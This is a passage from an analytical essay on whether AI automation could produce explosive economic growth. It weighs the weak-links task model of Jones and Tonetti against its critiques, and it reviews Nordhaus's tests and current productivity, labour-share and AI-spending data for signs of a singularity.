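Based on past patterns, Φ is 0.95, just below one. Keeping the other numbers fixed, it passes one when the task elasticity exceeds about 0.32, barely above the assumed 0.3, and it reaches 1.3 at an elasticity of 0.5. The 19% growth rate is also sensitive to small changes in Φ, because long-run growth of income per person is Φ/(1 − Φ) times population growth, which the model sets at 1% a year. If Φ were 0.9, growth would approach 9%. With a constant population, growth would eventually stop while Φ is below one.

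The slow start is much less sensitive. If Φ is 1.3 and growth starts at 2% a year, the earlier formula for the blow-up date, with v equal to Φ − 1, puts infinite income roughly 170 years away. Jones and Tonetti therefore make a good case that automation at its historical pace would not produce explosive growth soon, but their case about the long run is weak.

The second simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual US rate. Its date of 2060 is therefore better understood as 40 years after the whole economy starts to improve like the computer industry, which it has not yet done. Weak links account for much of those 40 years, since the simple formula gives only 23 years with Φ at 2.06 and growth starting at 4.2%.

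The figures are still changing. The January draft projected that income in 2060 would be 19% above its trend if past patterns continued, and the March version lowered this to 13%. Jones's slides from May show faster growth in the computer-like economy. Bayesian Investor gives that growth as 13% by 2040, up from almost 10% in March.

The two simulations differ in speed, but the long-run outcome depends on whether some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti suggest a few tasks that seem likely to need people for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If 5% of tasks always needed people, unlimited automation of the other 95% would multiply output by 3.6 at an elasticity of 0.3, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve. If the human share fell to zero, growth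 would explode. Jones and Tonetti can fit the model to the history of automation since 1950 with any of these outcomes, so we can't use that history to predict which one will happen.

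## Critiques of the argument that growth stays confined

The argument that growth stays confined depends on the assumptions that the least productive tasks limit total output and that some tasks will keep needing people. Most critics accept that production has bottlenecks today but doubt that these will last, or that a shrinking sector must lose its influence on growth.

### When machines keep taking over new tasks

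The estimate that infinite software would add about 2% to output assumes that the set of tasks software can do stays fixed. If machines take on more tasks as they multiply, capital can replace labour much more easily than one task can replace another.

To see how much more easily, take the formula for income shares from Aghion and colleagues, in which machines do a fraction β of all tasks. Written with the task elasticity σ, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share is

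[β/(1 − β)]^(1/σ) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Suppose that whenever capital per worker rises by 1%, the number of automated tasks per human task, β/(1 − β), rises by ε%. The ratio of shares then changes in proportion to (K/L)^((σ−1+ε)/σ). An ordinary CES function of capital and labour behaves in the same way if

factor elasticity = task elasticity / (1 − ε)

| Task elasticity | Factor elasticity if ε is 0 | If ε is 0.5 | If ε is 0.8 |
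|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

The factor elasticity is above one when ε is above 1 − σ. For example, if the task elasticity σ is 0.5 and ε is 0.6, the factor elasticity is 1.25, the value in Nordhaus's simulation. Davidson and colleagues found that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. In this simple model, "fast enough" means ε stays above 1 − σ.

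Suppose machines are so plentiful that only the human tasks limit output, and the workforce and its productivity are constant. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks at a rate x, output grows at x/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.3, growth of 20% a year requires that share to shrink by 14% a year, which halves it about every five years. At the pace Jones and Tonetti estimate for US private business since 1950, halving it takes about 41 years.

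The number of machines also limits how much automation can raise output. Suppose the existing machines can do as much work as ten times the human workforce. Once they do ten elevenths of all tasks, each automated task gets only as much work as each task done by people. Automating more tasks then adds nothing, and output stays at 11 times what people could produce alone until firms build more machines. Tadepalli proves a version of this for AI research, with computing power in place of machines.

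In *Capital and Wages*, Acemoglu (2024) gives an economic reason why automation would speed up as capital accumulates. When capital is abundant, a technology that uses a lot of it is worth more to firms, so its inventors earn more. More abundant capital therefore typically leads to more automation. The textbook result that more capital raises wages holds only if technology stays the same, and this added automation can reverse it.

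But a response of this kind can accelerate growth only if it is strong enough and continues. Acemoglu also builds a growth model in which firms choose how much to automate, and income per person still grows at a steady rate in the long run.

Jones replies that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. He is right about the level of output. At a task elasticity of 0.3, cutting the human share of tasks from 100% to 10% and then from 10% to 1% raises the ceiling on output 27-fold each time, so nearly all of the gain in dollars comes from the last few tasks. But the growth rate depends on how quickly the human share is shrinking, so rapid automation could produce rapid growth well before the last tasks are automated.

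A small share of tasks that can never be automated is a more serious problem. If 3% of tasks always need people, there can be at most about 32 automated tasks per human task. As the economy approaches that limit, ε falls to zero and the factor elasticity falls back to the task elasticity.

Whether people will always have some tasks left to do depends on how hard the hardest tasks are. Suppose AI's abilities grow exponentially and can be ranked on the same scale as the difficulty of tasks. If difficulty has an upper limit, perhaps because the abilities of human brains are limited, machines will reach it at a finite date. If difficulty has no limit, machines might take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and people would always have some left. Growth could still be fast in that case, because the share of tasks left to people would approach zero.

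Nobody has good evidence on how fast AI could spread through the tasks of the whole economy. Even for AI research, the 95% interval for Tadepalli's estimate of returns to capability runs from 0.60 to 8.22, and an explosion requires a value above one. The other requirement, that AI do more work per unit of computing, is even harder to judge. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly and in 85% of the fifth where it improves fastest.

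### A proof that allows for weak links

In *Data-Driven Automation*, production causes machines to spread to new tasks. Whenever a firm performs a task, it generates data on how to do it, and the data make machines better at that task. Machine productivity is proportional to D^η, where D is the accumulated data and η is between zero and one, so data have diminishing returns. For each task, firms use machines or workers, whichever is cheaper.

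The paper shows by contradiction that when tasks are complements, machines eventually take over almost all of them. Suppose automation stopped at some point. Machines would keep improving at the tasks they already did, and because tasks are complements, the rent on machines would fall towards zero relative to wages. Machines would also keep getting better at the other tasks, because the people doing them would still generate data. Eventually a machine would do the next task more cheaply than a worker, and a firm would switch to the machine.

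In this model, work on a bottleneck task produces data that helps to automate it. The harder it is to do without a task, the more of it firms produce even while machines are bad at it, and the more data they collect. If tasks are very good substitutes, firms can instead concentrate their machines on a few tasks with plenty of data, and the rest of the economy may never be automated.

With a fixed number of machines, however, automation is slow and growth fades. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. If the power is minus one, for example, the share halves between year 10 and year 20, again by year 40, and again by year 80.

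Investment changes this result, and a simplified case shows why. Suppose machines do everything, never wear out, and cost a fraction s of output each year. Then:

- The stock of machines, K, equals s times all past output.
- The stock of data also grows with all past output, so it is proportional to K.
- Output per machine is therefore proportional to K^η, and so is the growth rate of the machine stock.

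This is the earlier blow-up equation with v equal to η. Any positive η is enough to make output infinite at a finite date, even if returns to data diminish steeply. The full proof also covers machines that wear out and households that choose how much to save.

A finite date can still be far off if η is small. The proof also assumes that machines can learn every task from data and improve without limit, and that data never go out of date. The paper suggests that tasks AI cannot yet do at all may just be a "cold start" problem, which human experts can solve by producing the first data. If even one essential task could not be learned this way, the conclusion would fail.

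The proof is therefore a good answer to the claim that a low task elasticity rules out a singularity. But it provides little evidence about whether permanent weak links exist, because it assumes they do not.

### A sector that outruns its shrinking share

Another objection is compatible with permanent bottlenecks. A sector can contribute more to growth every year even as its share of the economy shrinks, provided its own growth rate rises faster than its share falls. Houlden (2026) gives a condition for this.

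Let X be the output of the fast sector, and let its growth rate be proportional to X^v. Everything else stays constant. When the elasticity σ between the two is below one and X is large, the fast sector's share of spending is roughly proportional to X^((σ−1)/σ), which falls as X grows. Its contribution to total growth is its share times its growth rate, and is therefore proportional to

X^(v − (1−σ)/σ)

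The contribution keeps rising if the exponent is positive, which means

σ > 1/(1 + v)

In Houlden's example, v is 4/9, so the elasticity has to be above 9/13, or about 0.69. If the sector only grows at a constant rate, v is zero and the threshold is one, as in the usual Baumol argument.

The condition is correct, but even if it is met and X goes to infinity, total output only approaches the ceiling calculated earlier for infinite software. If the fast sector starts with half of spending and the elasticity is 0.7, that ceiling is 2^(0.7/0.3), or about five times the starting level. The table shows this economy over time when the fast sector initially grows by 20% a year, so that its output becomes infinite after 11.25 years.

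| Time left until the blow-up | Output of the fast sector | Its share of spending | Growth of total output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.25 years | 1 | 50% | 10% a year | 1 |
| 5.6 years | 4.8 | 34% | 14% | 1.9 |
| 6 months | 1,000 | 5% | 21% | 4.5 |
| 9 days | 1 million | 0.3% | 25% | 5.0 |
| 27 minutes | 1 trillion | 0.0007% | 31% | 5.0 |

In this case, the growth rate rises without bound and passes Nordhaus's threshold, but most of the gain in output comes before then. Growth would not pass 100% a year until the fast sector had multiplied its output by about 10^44. If the slow factor grew by 2% a year in the meantime, total output would end at about 6.3 times its starting level instead of five times. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as the slow factor.

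The ceiling also implies that the sector must have a Type II explosion. If the sector's output were finite at every date, total output would always stay below the ceiling, so its growth couldn't keep rising forever. A sector with a Type I explosion would therefore eventually stop accelerating the economy.

These results depend heavily on the elasticity. At 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the starting level, which would be an economic transformation. The computing data discussed earlier fit elasticities both above and below 0.69, so they don't show whether Houlden's condition holds.

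### Research aimed at bottlenecks

In Jones and Tonetti's model, one stock of ideas makes both machines and people more productive at every task. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that firms have strong incentives to aim their research at the bottlenecks.

The incentive to improve a bottleneck grows automatically as its share of spending rises. Improving a task by 1% raises output by 1% times the task's share of spending. If a bottleneck's share rises from 10% to 90%, the gain from each 1% improvement rises from 0.1% of output to 0.9%, so one would expect inventors to move into that field.

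The gain from moving researchers into a field depends on the returns to research in that field. If a field receives nine times as much research effort and its returns ratio r is one, its technology eventually becomes nine times better. If r is 0.5, it becomes three times better. Both are one-time gains, because research effort can't keep moving into the field indefinitely. Lasting growth requires total research effort to keep rising, which AI researchers might make possible.

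Hospitals, schools and restaurants have been large markets for decades, yet Duernecker and colleagues found that their productivity has grown very slowly. Some of this apparent slowness may be mismeasurement. But today's bottlenecks are partly the tasks where earlier research failed, so research on them will probably yield less than average returns to research suggest.

Coey answers that past returns may not apply either. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work and choose more promising experiments. In the research equation used earlier, this would lower β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find, and raise λ, which measures the returns to additional research effort. If λ went from 0.75 to 0.9 and β from 1 to 0.8, the returns ratio would rise from 0.75 to 1.13. Coey cites accumulating anecdotes for such a change but gives no estimate.

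The feedback that Jones and Tonetti estimate from past patterns is only just too weak for an explosion, so a modest change could still matter in the very long run. It would matter much less over the next few decades.

### Digital workers

Coey also proposes adding AI workers to the model as a third input:

output of a task = machines × their productivity + people × their productivity + digital workers × their productivity

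Firms can create more digital workers by investing in AI, whereas the human workforce grows slowly. This could remove what Coey calls the main drag on growth.

Adding digital workers to Jones and Tonetti's model is a smaller formal change than it seems, because machines in the model are already perfect substitutes for people in the tasks they can do. A digital worker is another type of machine, and its effect on growth depends on which tasks it can do and at what cost. If digital workers can do every remaining task, labour is no longer scarce and output can grow as fast as firms can build the computers and robots they need. The gain is limited if they can work only at a computer, because physical tasks remain a bottleneck.

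Much of the disagreement about growth therefore comes from disagreement about how soon robots will do general physical work. Someone who expects this within a few years can accept a task elasticity of 0.2 or 0.3 and still predict explosive growth, because that elasticity constrains growth only while some essential input is scarce. Energy or materials might then become the scarce input. Someone who expects caring for a confused patient or rewiring an old building to need people for several decades will predict slow growth from the same model.

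AI could also ease a bottleneck without fully automating it. Coey points out that people often do tasks together with AI, whereas the model assigns each task to either a machine or a worker. Suppose nurses work with AI equipment, the elasticity of substitution between them is one, and the equipment receives 20% of the income from nursing. If the effective quantity of equipment grows by 30% a year, the same number of nurses can provide 6% more care each year, so growth limited by nursing would be 6% instead of zero. If the elasticity is below one, though, the equipment's share of income shrinks and the gain fades, as it does in the economy as a whole.

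### New goods and new tasks

Software's current share of spending reflects its current uses. If AI led to many new products, that share would be a poor guide to AI's future importance, just as the share spent on internet services in 1990 was a poor guide to theirs.

A steady stream of new products can support growth even if each one eventually loses its share of spending. Suppose one new AI product appears each year. For five years it receives 1% of spending while its quantity grows by 50% a year, and after that it becomes so cheap that spending on it is negligible. Five products are always in this five-year period, and together they receive 5% of spending and add 2.5 percentage points to growth. An analysis of only one product would miss this sustained growth, because each product's contribution disappears after five years.

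For these products to add 20 points to growth, eight new ones would have to appear every year and together take up 40% of spending. Their contribution could never exceed 50 points, because their combined share of spending can't exceed 100%. A singularity would therefore require each new generation of products to grow faster than the last.

Treating new products as weak links from the beginning also creates a technical problem. In a CES function with an elasticity below one, output is zero if any input is zero, but the economy produced output before the computer existed. New products must therefore start as additions people can do without. They may become weak links later, once firms and households have reorganised around them, so an economy can acquire bottlenecks as it grows. Few banks, for example, could now go back to paper.

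*Data-Driven Automation* suggests that new tasks may also need people at first, because people can learn from much less data than AI needs. As they work, they generate the data that allow machines to take over. How long people keep this advantage depends on how quickly new tasks appear and how much AI can learn from similar tasks. If new tasks appear quickly, there is little data even on the most similar existing tasks, because those are recent too, but if they appear slowly, AI may be able to do them almost immediately.

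The growth of new tasks could support either side. It weakens forecasts that rely on software's current share of the economy, but it also makes it harder for machines to take over every task.

Some services may need people by definition. A parent might want a human teacher, or an audience a human violinist, even if a machine performed equally well. Whether this restrains growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between such services and everything else. Suppose the services start at 10% of spending and their quantity is fixed. If the elasticity is one, their share stays at 10%, and when everything else grows by 50% a year, total consumption grows by 45%. If the elasticity is 0.5, spending shifts towards them, and total consumption can never rise more than tenfold. Spending would shift further if people's taste for human services grew with income.

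A limit on consumption as measured in GDP is not necessarily a limit on how well off people are. Trammell argues that once self-replicating, general-purpose robots exist, prosperity could explode without GDP doing so, or the reverse. GDP growth statistics weight each good by its share of spending, so a forecast of slow GDP growth can be right even if machines provide an enormous variety of nearly free goods.

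### How Britain came to depend less on land

Economies have escaped dependence on an essential, scarce input before. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates how productivity in England changed between 1250 and 1870, and finds that land became much less important after 1760.

Bouscasse and colleagues infer productivity from wages and population. When land is fixed, more workers mean less land each, so wages fall unless productivity rises. Plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. The population then recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which suggests that productivity had barely changed. During the seventeenth century, wages began to rise above the level expected for that population, so they date the start of productivity growth to about 1600.

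For the years after 1760, they also use data on capital and land rents to estimate how land's weight in production changed. In their model, 1% more land would have raised output by 0.54% before the Industrial Revolution but by only 0.29% in 1860. They attribute the change to the spread of steam power.

The fall in land's weight accounts for much of the acceleration. To explain the data, Bouscasse and colleagues need productivity growth of 16% per decade between 1800 and 1870 if they keep that weight constant, but only 5% if they let it fall.

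In the earlier formula for fixed inputs, output grows faster when land has a smaller weight. If people and capital multiply as fast as output, output grows at the rate of productivity growth divided by land's weight. With productivity growth constant at 5% per decade, lowering land's weight from 0.54 to 0.29 raises output growth from about 9% to about 17% per decade.

*Explosive growth from substitution* compares AI to steam power. Between 1600 and 1800, towns and early industry grew but still depended on land, much as the computer industry has grown since 1970 while the economy still depends on labour. AI might remove the dependence on labour as steam removed the dependence on land. The essay contrasts steam with the invention of farming, which also raised productivity greatly but left people just as dependent on land.

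The British case is good evidence that a bottleneck can lose its importance within a century, but weak evidence for a singularity. Suppose labour's weight in production fell in the same proportion as land's did, from 0.65 to 0.35. With a constant workforce and technical progress of 1% a year, growth would rise from 1.5% to 2.9% a year and stay there unless the weight kept falling.

Labour may also be harder to replace than land was. *Explosive growth from substitution* points out that labour has far more varied uses than farmland, and that labour's share of income has fallen little so far in the 2020s. Britain could also import food and cotton, so its own land was never a completely fixed limit. The estimates come from a model that assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between land and other inputs at any given time. They show that land's weight fell, but not how an economy overcomes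 a bottleneck when the elasticity is well below one.

The comparison may understate what AI could do, because growth after 1760 depended partly on how quickly the population could expand, and people multiply slowly. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. If machines replaced labour, the number of machines would have to grow instead, and factories might be able to double it within a few years.

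### Ranking the critiques

The table starts with the critique that assumes the least. Those lower down do not necessarily lead to a stronger conclusion.

| Critique | What has to be true | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Today's share is a poor guide | AI leads to new products that people spend money on | A small software sector does not imply a small effect, but growth need not accelerate |
| Britain escaped its dependence on land | Labour's weight in production can fall substantially, as land's did | Higher growth, which may be steady |
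| Research will target bottlenecks | Research pays off in fields where progress has been slow | A large one-time gain, or lasting growth if total research effort keeps rising |
| Machines keep taking over tasks | The human share of tasks shrinks towards zero fast enough, and firms can build enough machines | Growth no longer limited by labour, and a singularity if machines also keep improving |
| A fast sector outruns its shrinking share | The sector itself has a Type II explosion, and the elasticity is above 1/(1 + v) | Accelerating growth for a while, but finite output |

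The critique that automation will keep spreading is the most important of these, because it is the only one under which output could grow without limit. Digital workers are one way automation could spread, and research aimed at bottlenecks could speed it up. However, a small set of essential tasks that machines never learn to do would be enough to limit output again.

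## Reading the economic data for signs of a singularity

If machines take over the last essential tasks, economic statistics should eventually show growth accelerating. Nordhaus used his model of production to derive six tests that anyone can repeat with published data. In the opening of his 2021 article, reprinted in Climateer Invest's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), he tentatively concludes that a singularity is not near, and adds that the tests can give early warning of one. The results in the third column of this table come from his January 2017 draft.

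| Test | What the model predicts | Nordhaus's finding | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above one | Ambiguous, close to one | Still unsettled |
| Productivity growth | Keeps rising | Negative | Near its long-run average |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Positive, but about a century away | Rising, with labour's share at a record low |
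| Ratio of capital to output | Rises faster and faster | Negative | Unclear, because the prediction is disputed |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Positive, but more than a century away | Rising slowly |
| Productivity growth outside information technology | Speeds up if statistics miss progress in computing | Negative | No break in productivity for the whole economy |

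Nordhaus estimated when the singularity would arrive by extending the two rising shares until they reached 80%. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share reaches that level. According to Futurism, an earlier version of the paper had seven tests, including one for falling prices of capital goods, and again only two were positive. Most of this evidence is older than today's AI. Several files in Nordhaus's *Data and Code* (2021) date from 2014 or 2016.

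The Stanford Digital Economy Lab regularly updates three of the tests: productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share. It drops the elasticity and hidden productivity growth because they are hard to measure regularly, and the capital–output ratio because a singularity could raise or lower it. It adds other series, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12.

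### Productivity growth

Nordhaus found that total factor productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year between 2000 and 2014. He considered this decidedly negative for the singularity hypothesis, but noted that faster growth would not prove much, because it could have other causes.

More recent figures are better but not unusual. Output per hour in US non-farm business grew by 2.3% a year between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That compares with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2% since 1947. An investment boom can raise output per hour without better technology, by giving workers more equipment. Total factor productivity is a better guide, and the Stanford tracker shows no break in it.

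Productivity figures for a single quarter are a poor guide. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first estimates for that quarter, which were growth of 3.6% overall and 0.3% in manufacturing. A month later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised the overall figure to 4.9%, the highest since 2020, and manufacturing to a fall of 0.5%. These rates are annualised, which magnifies small errors. Growth over the whole year was revised much less, from the 2.1% in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%.

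The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, is more optimistic. Fortune (2026) quotes him as calling the recent gains a "productivity revival" that shows the power of AI. He has found a small group of users who use AI agents to complete whole workflows in hours instead of weeks. That is good evidence about those users, but the timing of the national figures fits less well with AI as the cause. Business-sector productivity grew by 3.0% in 2024 and only 2.2% in 2025, according to the August release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while spending on AI computing more than doubled. Firms may need time to use AI well, but if so, the earlier gains probably had another cause.

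### Capital's share of income

When Nordhaus wrote, capital's share of US income had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that rate, it would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. He considered the measured rise an upper bound, because some of it may come from housing or from errors in the data.

Labour's share of non-farm business output has since fallen to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47.3% goes to capital in the broadest sense, including profits and depreciation. The projected date for capital's share to reach 80% depends heavily on which years one extrapolates from. At Nordhaus's pace, it would take another 70 years. Labour's share was 53.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), and if it kept falling as fast as it did over the next three quarters, capital's share would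 reach 80% in about 22 years.

The recent fall also looks more like an effect of inflation than of automation. By definition, labour's share falls when the price of output rises faster than the labour cost of producing it. In the second quarter of 2026, prices in non-farm business rose at an annual rate of 7.0%, while labour costs per unit of output rose 1.3% and productivity grew only 1.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Higher energy prices, for example, can raise oil producers' profits and reduce labour's share without replacing workers.

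Wages also show no sign of a singularity. In Nordhaus's model, wage growth accelerates even as labour's share of income falls, but real hourly pay rose by only 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Slow wage growth doesn't rule out automation, because wages can stagnate if machines are perfect substitutes for workers.

### The ratio of capital to output

Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster and faster relative to output. Instead, the ratio of all private capital to output fell by 0.5% a year between 1960 and 1990, by 1.2% a year in the 1990s and by 0.2% a year between 2000 and 2012. Information equipment did grow faster than output, but its lead shrank from 6.4 percentage points a year to 5.5 and then 3.9.

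The Stanford lab has a good objection to this test. Suppose Nordhaus's economy has just reached growth of 20% a year, with capital's share at 80% and a constant workforce. Effective capital must then be growing by 25% a year, of which 10 points come from better machines and 15 from more machines. If statisticians count a machine that is twice as good as two machines, the ratio of capital to output rises by about 5% a year. If they ignore quality, the ratio falls by about 5% a year. Official statistics adjust for only some of the improvement in quality, so the ratio could move in either direction during a singularity.

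### Information capital's share of all capital

Information-processing equipment rose from 1.8% of private capital in 1960 to 4.5% in 1990, then fell to 3.7% in 2012. Intellectual property, which includes software, research and entertainment, rose from 2.8% to 6.4% between 1960 and 2012. Their combined share rose from 4.6% to 10.1%. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach 80% in about 137 more years, which is consistent with Nordhaus's conclusion that this is more than a century away.

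Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) shows that information equipment's share of all business equipment fell from 2000 to 2015. Even with the present boom in data centres, the share has only recovered to its level in the early 2000s, after an internet boom that did not lead to a singularity. The measure leaves out some investment, since the buildings that house the computers count as structures, not equipment.

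### Progress that the statistics miss

Productivity may already be growing quickly without statisticians noticing. Nordhaus tested this by looking at the industries that use computers. If airlines, for example, bought computers that were much better than the statistics record, they would appear to produce more from the same inputs, and their measured productivity would jump.

Nordhaus found no broad jump in productivity growth. Between 1987 and 2014, total factor productivity grew by 7.6% a year in computers and electronics, but by 2.7% in the next fastest industry, air transport. Productivity growth sped up after 2000 in some industries and slowed in others, with no clear relation to how much they used computers. He also calculated that businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002, so most of any unmeasured progress in that technology should have appeared in those businesses'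 productivity.

Improvements in AI quality could have added up to 4 percentage points to US growth in 2025, according to Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound. If business customers had received close to that much value, total factor productivity should have jumped, but it did not. Either better AI has so far been worth much less to users than benchmark scores suggest, or the gains are in industries whose output is hard to measure, such as finance and health care.

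### What the Stanford tracker counts as evidence

In July 2026, the tracker rated two of its 12 series as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. The two strong series were capital's share of income and the share of business capital made up of software and research. The four mild ones were real interest rates, electricity generation, information equipment's share of equipment, and software's share of software and research capital. None of these six series measures output or productivity.

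To rate a series, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019. It then simulates how the series might have moved if it had only fluctuated around its 2010 level, and compares the latest value with these simulations. A value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% counts as strong evidence. By chance alone, two or three of the 12 series would reach at least the mild category.

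Six is more than that, but the method counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Capital's share and the software and research share are both in the strong category because they kept rising as they had before modern AI. The positive series also overlap. A boom in data centres could raise electricity generation, interest rates and information equipment's share together, even if the data centres turn out not to be useful. In the tracker's June version, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Trammell wrote that the macroeconomic data still showed little evidence of a rapid wave of automation.

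### AI spending: price, quantity and investment

AI is easier to see in data on the sector itself. Korinek and McKelvey estimate US spending on AI computing from electricity use and the rental prices of chips. They measure computing in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The shares below are based on GDP of about $28, $29 and $31 trillion.

| Year | Spending on AI computing | Share of GDP | Computing, in H100 equivalents |
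|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $37 billion | 0.13% | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | $90 billion | 0.31% | 3.4 million |
| 2025 | $219 billion | 0.71% | 10.7 million |

In 2025, spending on computing rose 2.4-fold and the amount of computing rose 3.1-fold, so the price of a unit of computing fell by about 23%. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the output of AI models in use, adjusted for quality, grew 39-fold in a year. More computing accounts for a factor of about 3, and better software, which made each unit of computing more productive, accounts for a factor of about 12.

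The newsletter Import AI quotes the two economists' explanation that AI revenue grows only moderately because prices fall almost as fast as output rises. Spending on AI more than doubles each year, which is slow compared with a 39-fold rise in output but extremely fast compared with the rest of the economy. AI's share of the economy is therefore rising despite falling prices, as a singularity starting from a small sector would need.

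However, this spending is not revenue from customers. Korinek and McKelvey assume that about half the computing goes to developing models, which is an investment in future sales. They also hold the rental price of each type of chip constant over time, so if rents on older chips fell, actual spending grew more slowly than the table shows.

Much of the money comes from the five largest US technology firms. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that they made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025 and that forecasters expect roughly twice that in 2026. It argues that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match this spending. The investment is therefore good evidence that managers expect AI to be very profitable, but not that it already is. *Russell's Teapot* (Storm, 2026) calls the investment a bubble, pointing to a price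 war and to AI firms that cannot recover their rising costs.

An investment boom can also distort the growth figures. If investment doubles from $380 billion to $760 billion and all of it buys American products, it adds about 1.2% to GDP that year. If it then stays at $760 billion, it adds nothing further unless the new data centres raise output elsewhere. Imported chips add nothing even in the first year, because GDP excludes imports. This may help explain why Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put AI investment's contribution to US growth in 2025 at "basically zero", as quoted in *AI's Economic Balance Sheet* on the personal Xiaoxiaotu Blog.

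### Could the data stay silent until late?

Robin Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, points out that Nordhaus's tests reject only one model of a singularity. He still thinks the paper sets a good standard, and challenges others to find a simple model that fits the data better. The distinction between rejecting one model and rejecting all of them matters because in Hanson's own model of robots, nothing unusual happens until robots become cheaper than workers.

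A commenter in an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper goes further, arguing that self-accelerating AI would be almost invisible in economic data until it crossed a threshold. A simple example supports this. Suppose a sector with a constant relative price starts at 1% of output and doubles each year relative to the rest of the economy, which grows by 2% a year.

| Year | The sector's share of output | Growth of the whole economy over the next year |
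|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.03% | 2.0% |
| 0 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 6% |
| 4 | 14% | 16% |
| 5 | 24% | 27% |
| 7 | 56% | 60% |

The sector grows to half of the economy after 6.6 years. In year 0, growth of 3% would look like an ordinary good year. When growth reached 6% and the change became obvious, the economy would be two or three years from Nordhaus's 20% threshold, and some of that time would pass before the official statistics were published.

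A straight-line projection of the sector's share can underestimate its growth. In the example, the share rises by about 1.4 percentage points a year between years 0 and 2. At that pace, it would take another 32 years to reach half of output, but it takes less than five. Nordhaus's date of 2100 for capital's share has the same weakness, because it assumes that the share will not accelerate.

Calm national statistics are poor evidence against a singularity within the next ten years, as the objection holds, though they are much better evidence that one isn't already well advanced. AI in 2025 also resembled the early rows of the table, since its share of spending was below 1% and more than doubling each year. If that growth continued, AI computing would reach half of the economy in about 2031.

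There are good reasons to expect the doubling to stop well before then:

- **Investors would run out of money.** If the five technology firms kept doubling their investment, it would reach $6 trillion in 2029. That is about a fifth of today's US GDP, and roughly as much as all private investment in the country. Customers would have to start paying for most of it.
- **Computing could lose value as fast as it multiplies.** One commenter on Overcoming Bias suggests that the value of a calculation might halve every year, which would keep the sector in the example at 1% of output.
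- **Earlier booms slowed down.** In Nordhaus's data, the stock of computers grew 21% a year faster than output in the 1990s but only 6% a year faster between 2000 and 2012. For software, the gap fell from 18% a year before 1990 to 3% after 2000.

These make two years of doubling weak evidence for five more years of it. None of them sets a firm limit, though, since AI might earn enough to pay for its own growth.

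Interest rates could give an earlier warning because they depend on what people expect. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them a higher return. In the earlier formula for saving, with η at 2, each extra percentage point of expected consumption growth raises the real interest rate by two points. If expected growth rose from 2% to 5% a year, real rates would rise by six points. The Stanford tracker shows ten-year real rates elevated, but not clearly outside their historical range. Bond investors therefore don't seem to expect explosive growth within ten years, although they may be wrong.

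### Readings for and against a singularity

| Reading | Would count for a singularity | Would count against one | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | Growth that rises for several years, in many industries | Growth stays near 1% after AI has become a large part of the economy | It may barely move until a few years before growth explodes |
| Labour's share of income | A steady fall as productivity accelerates | A stable or rising share while AI spreads widely | Inflation, market power and housing can also lower it |
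| Customers' spending on AI, as a share of GDP | Doubles year after year, with customers paying from the gains AI brings them | Levels off while AI keeps getting cheaper | Investors may be funding the purchases, and free services don't count |
| Information capital's share of capital | Rises far above its level in 2000 | Falls back, as it did after 2000 | An investment bubble raises it too |
| Real interest rates | Rise by several points without a rise in government borrowing or other obvious cause | Stay low even as AI capabilities improve | Investors may not foresee a singularity |
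| Capital–output ratio | Rises quickly after full adjustment for quality | Little, since it can fall during a singularity | The result depends on how statisticians measure quality |
| Elasticity between AI and workers | Well above one across whole jobs, including physical work | Below one even for the newest systems | Past data can't reveal a sudden switch to machines |
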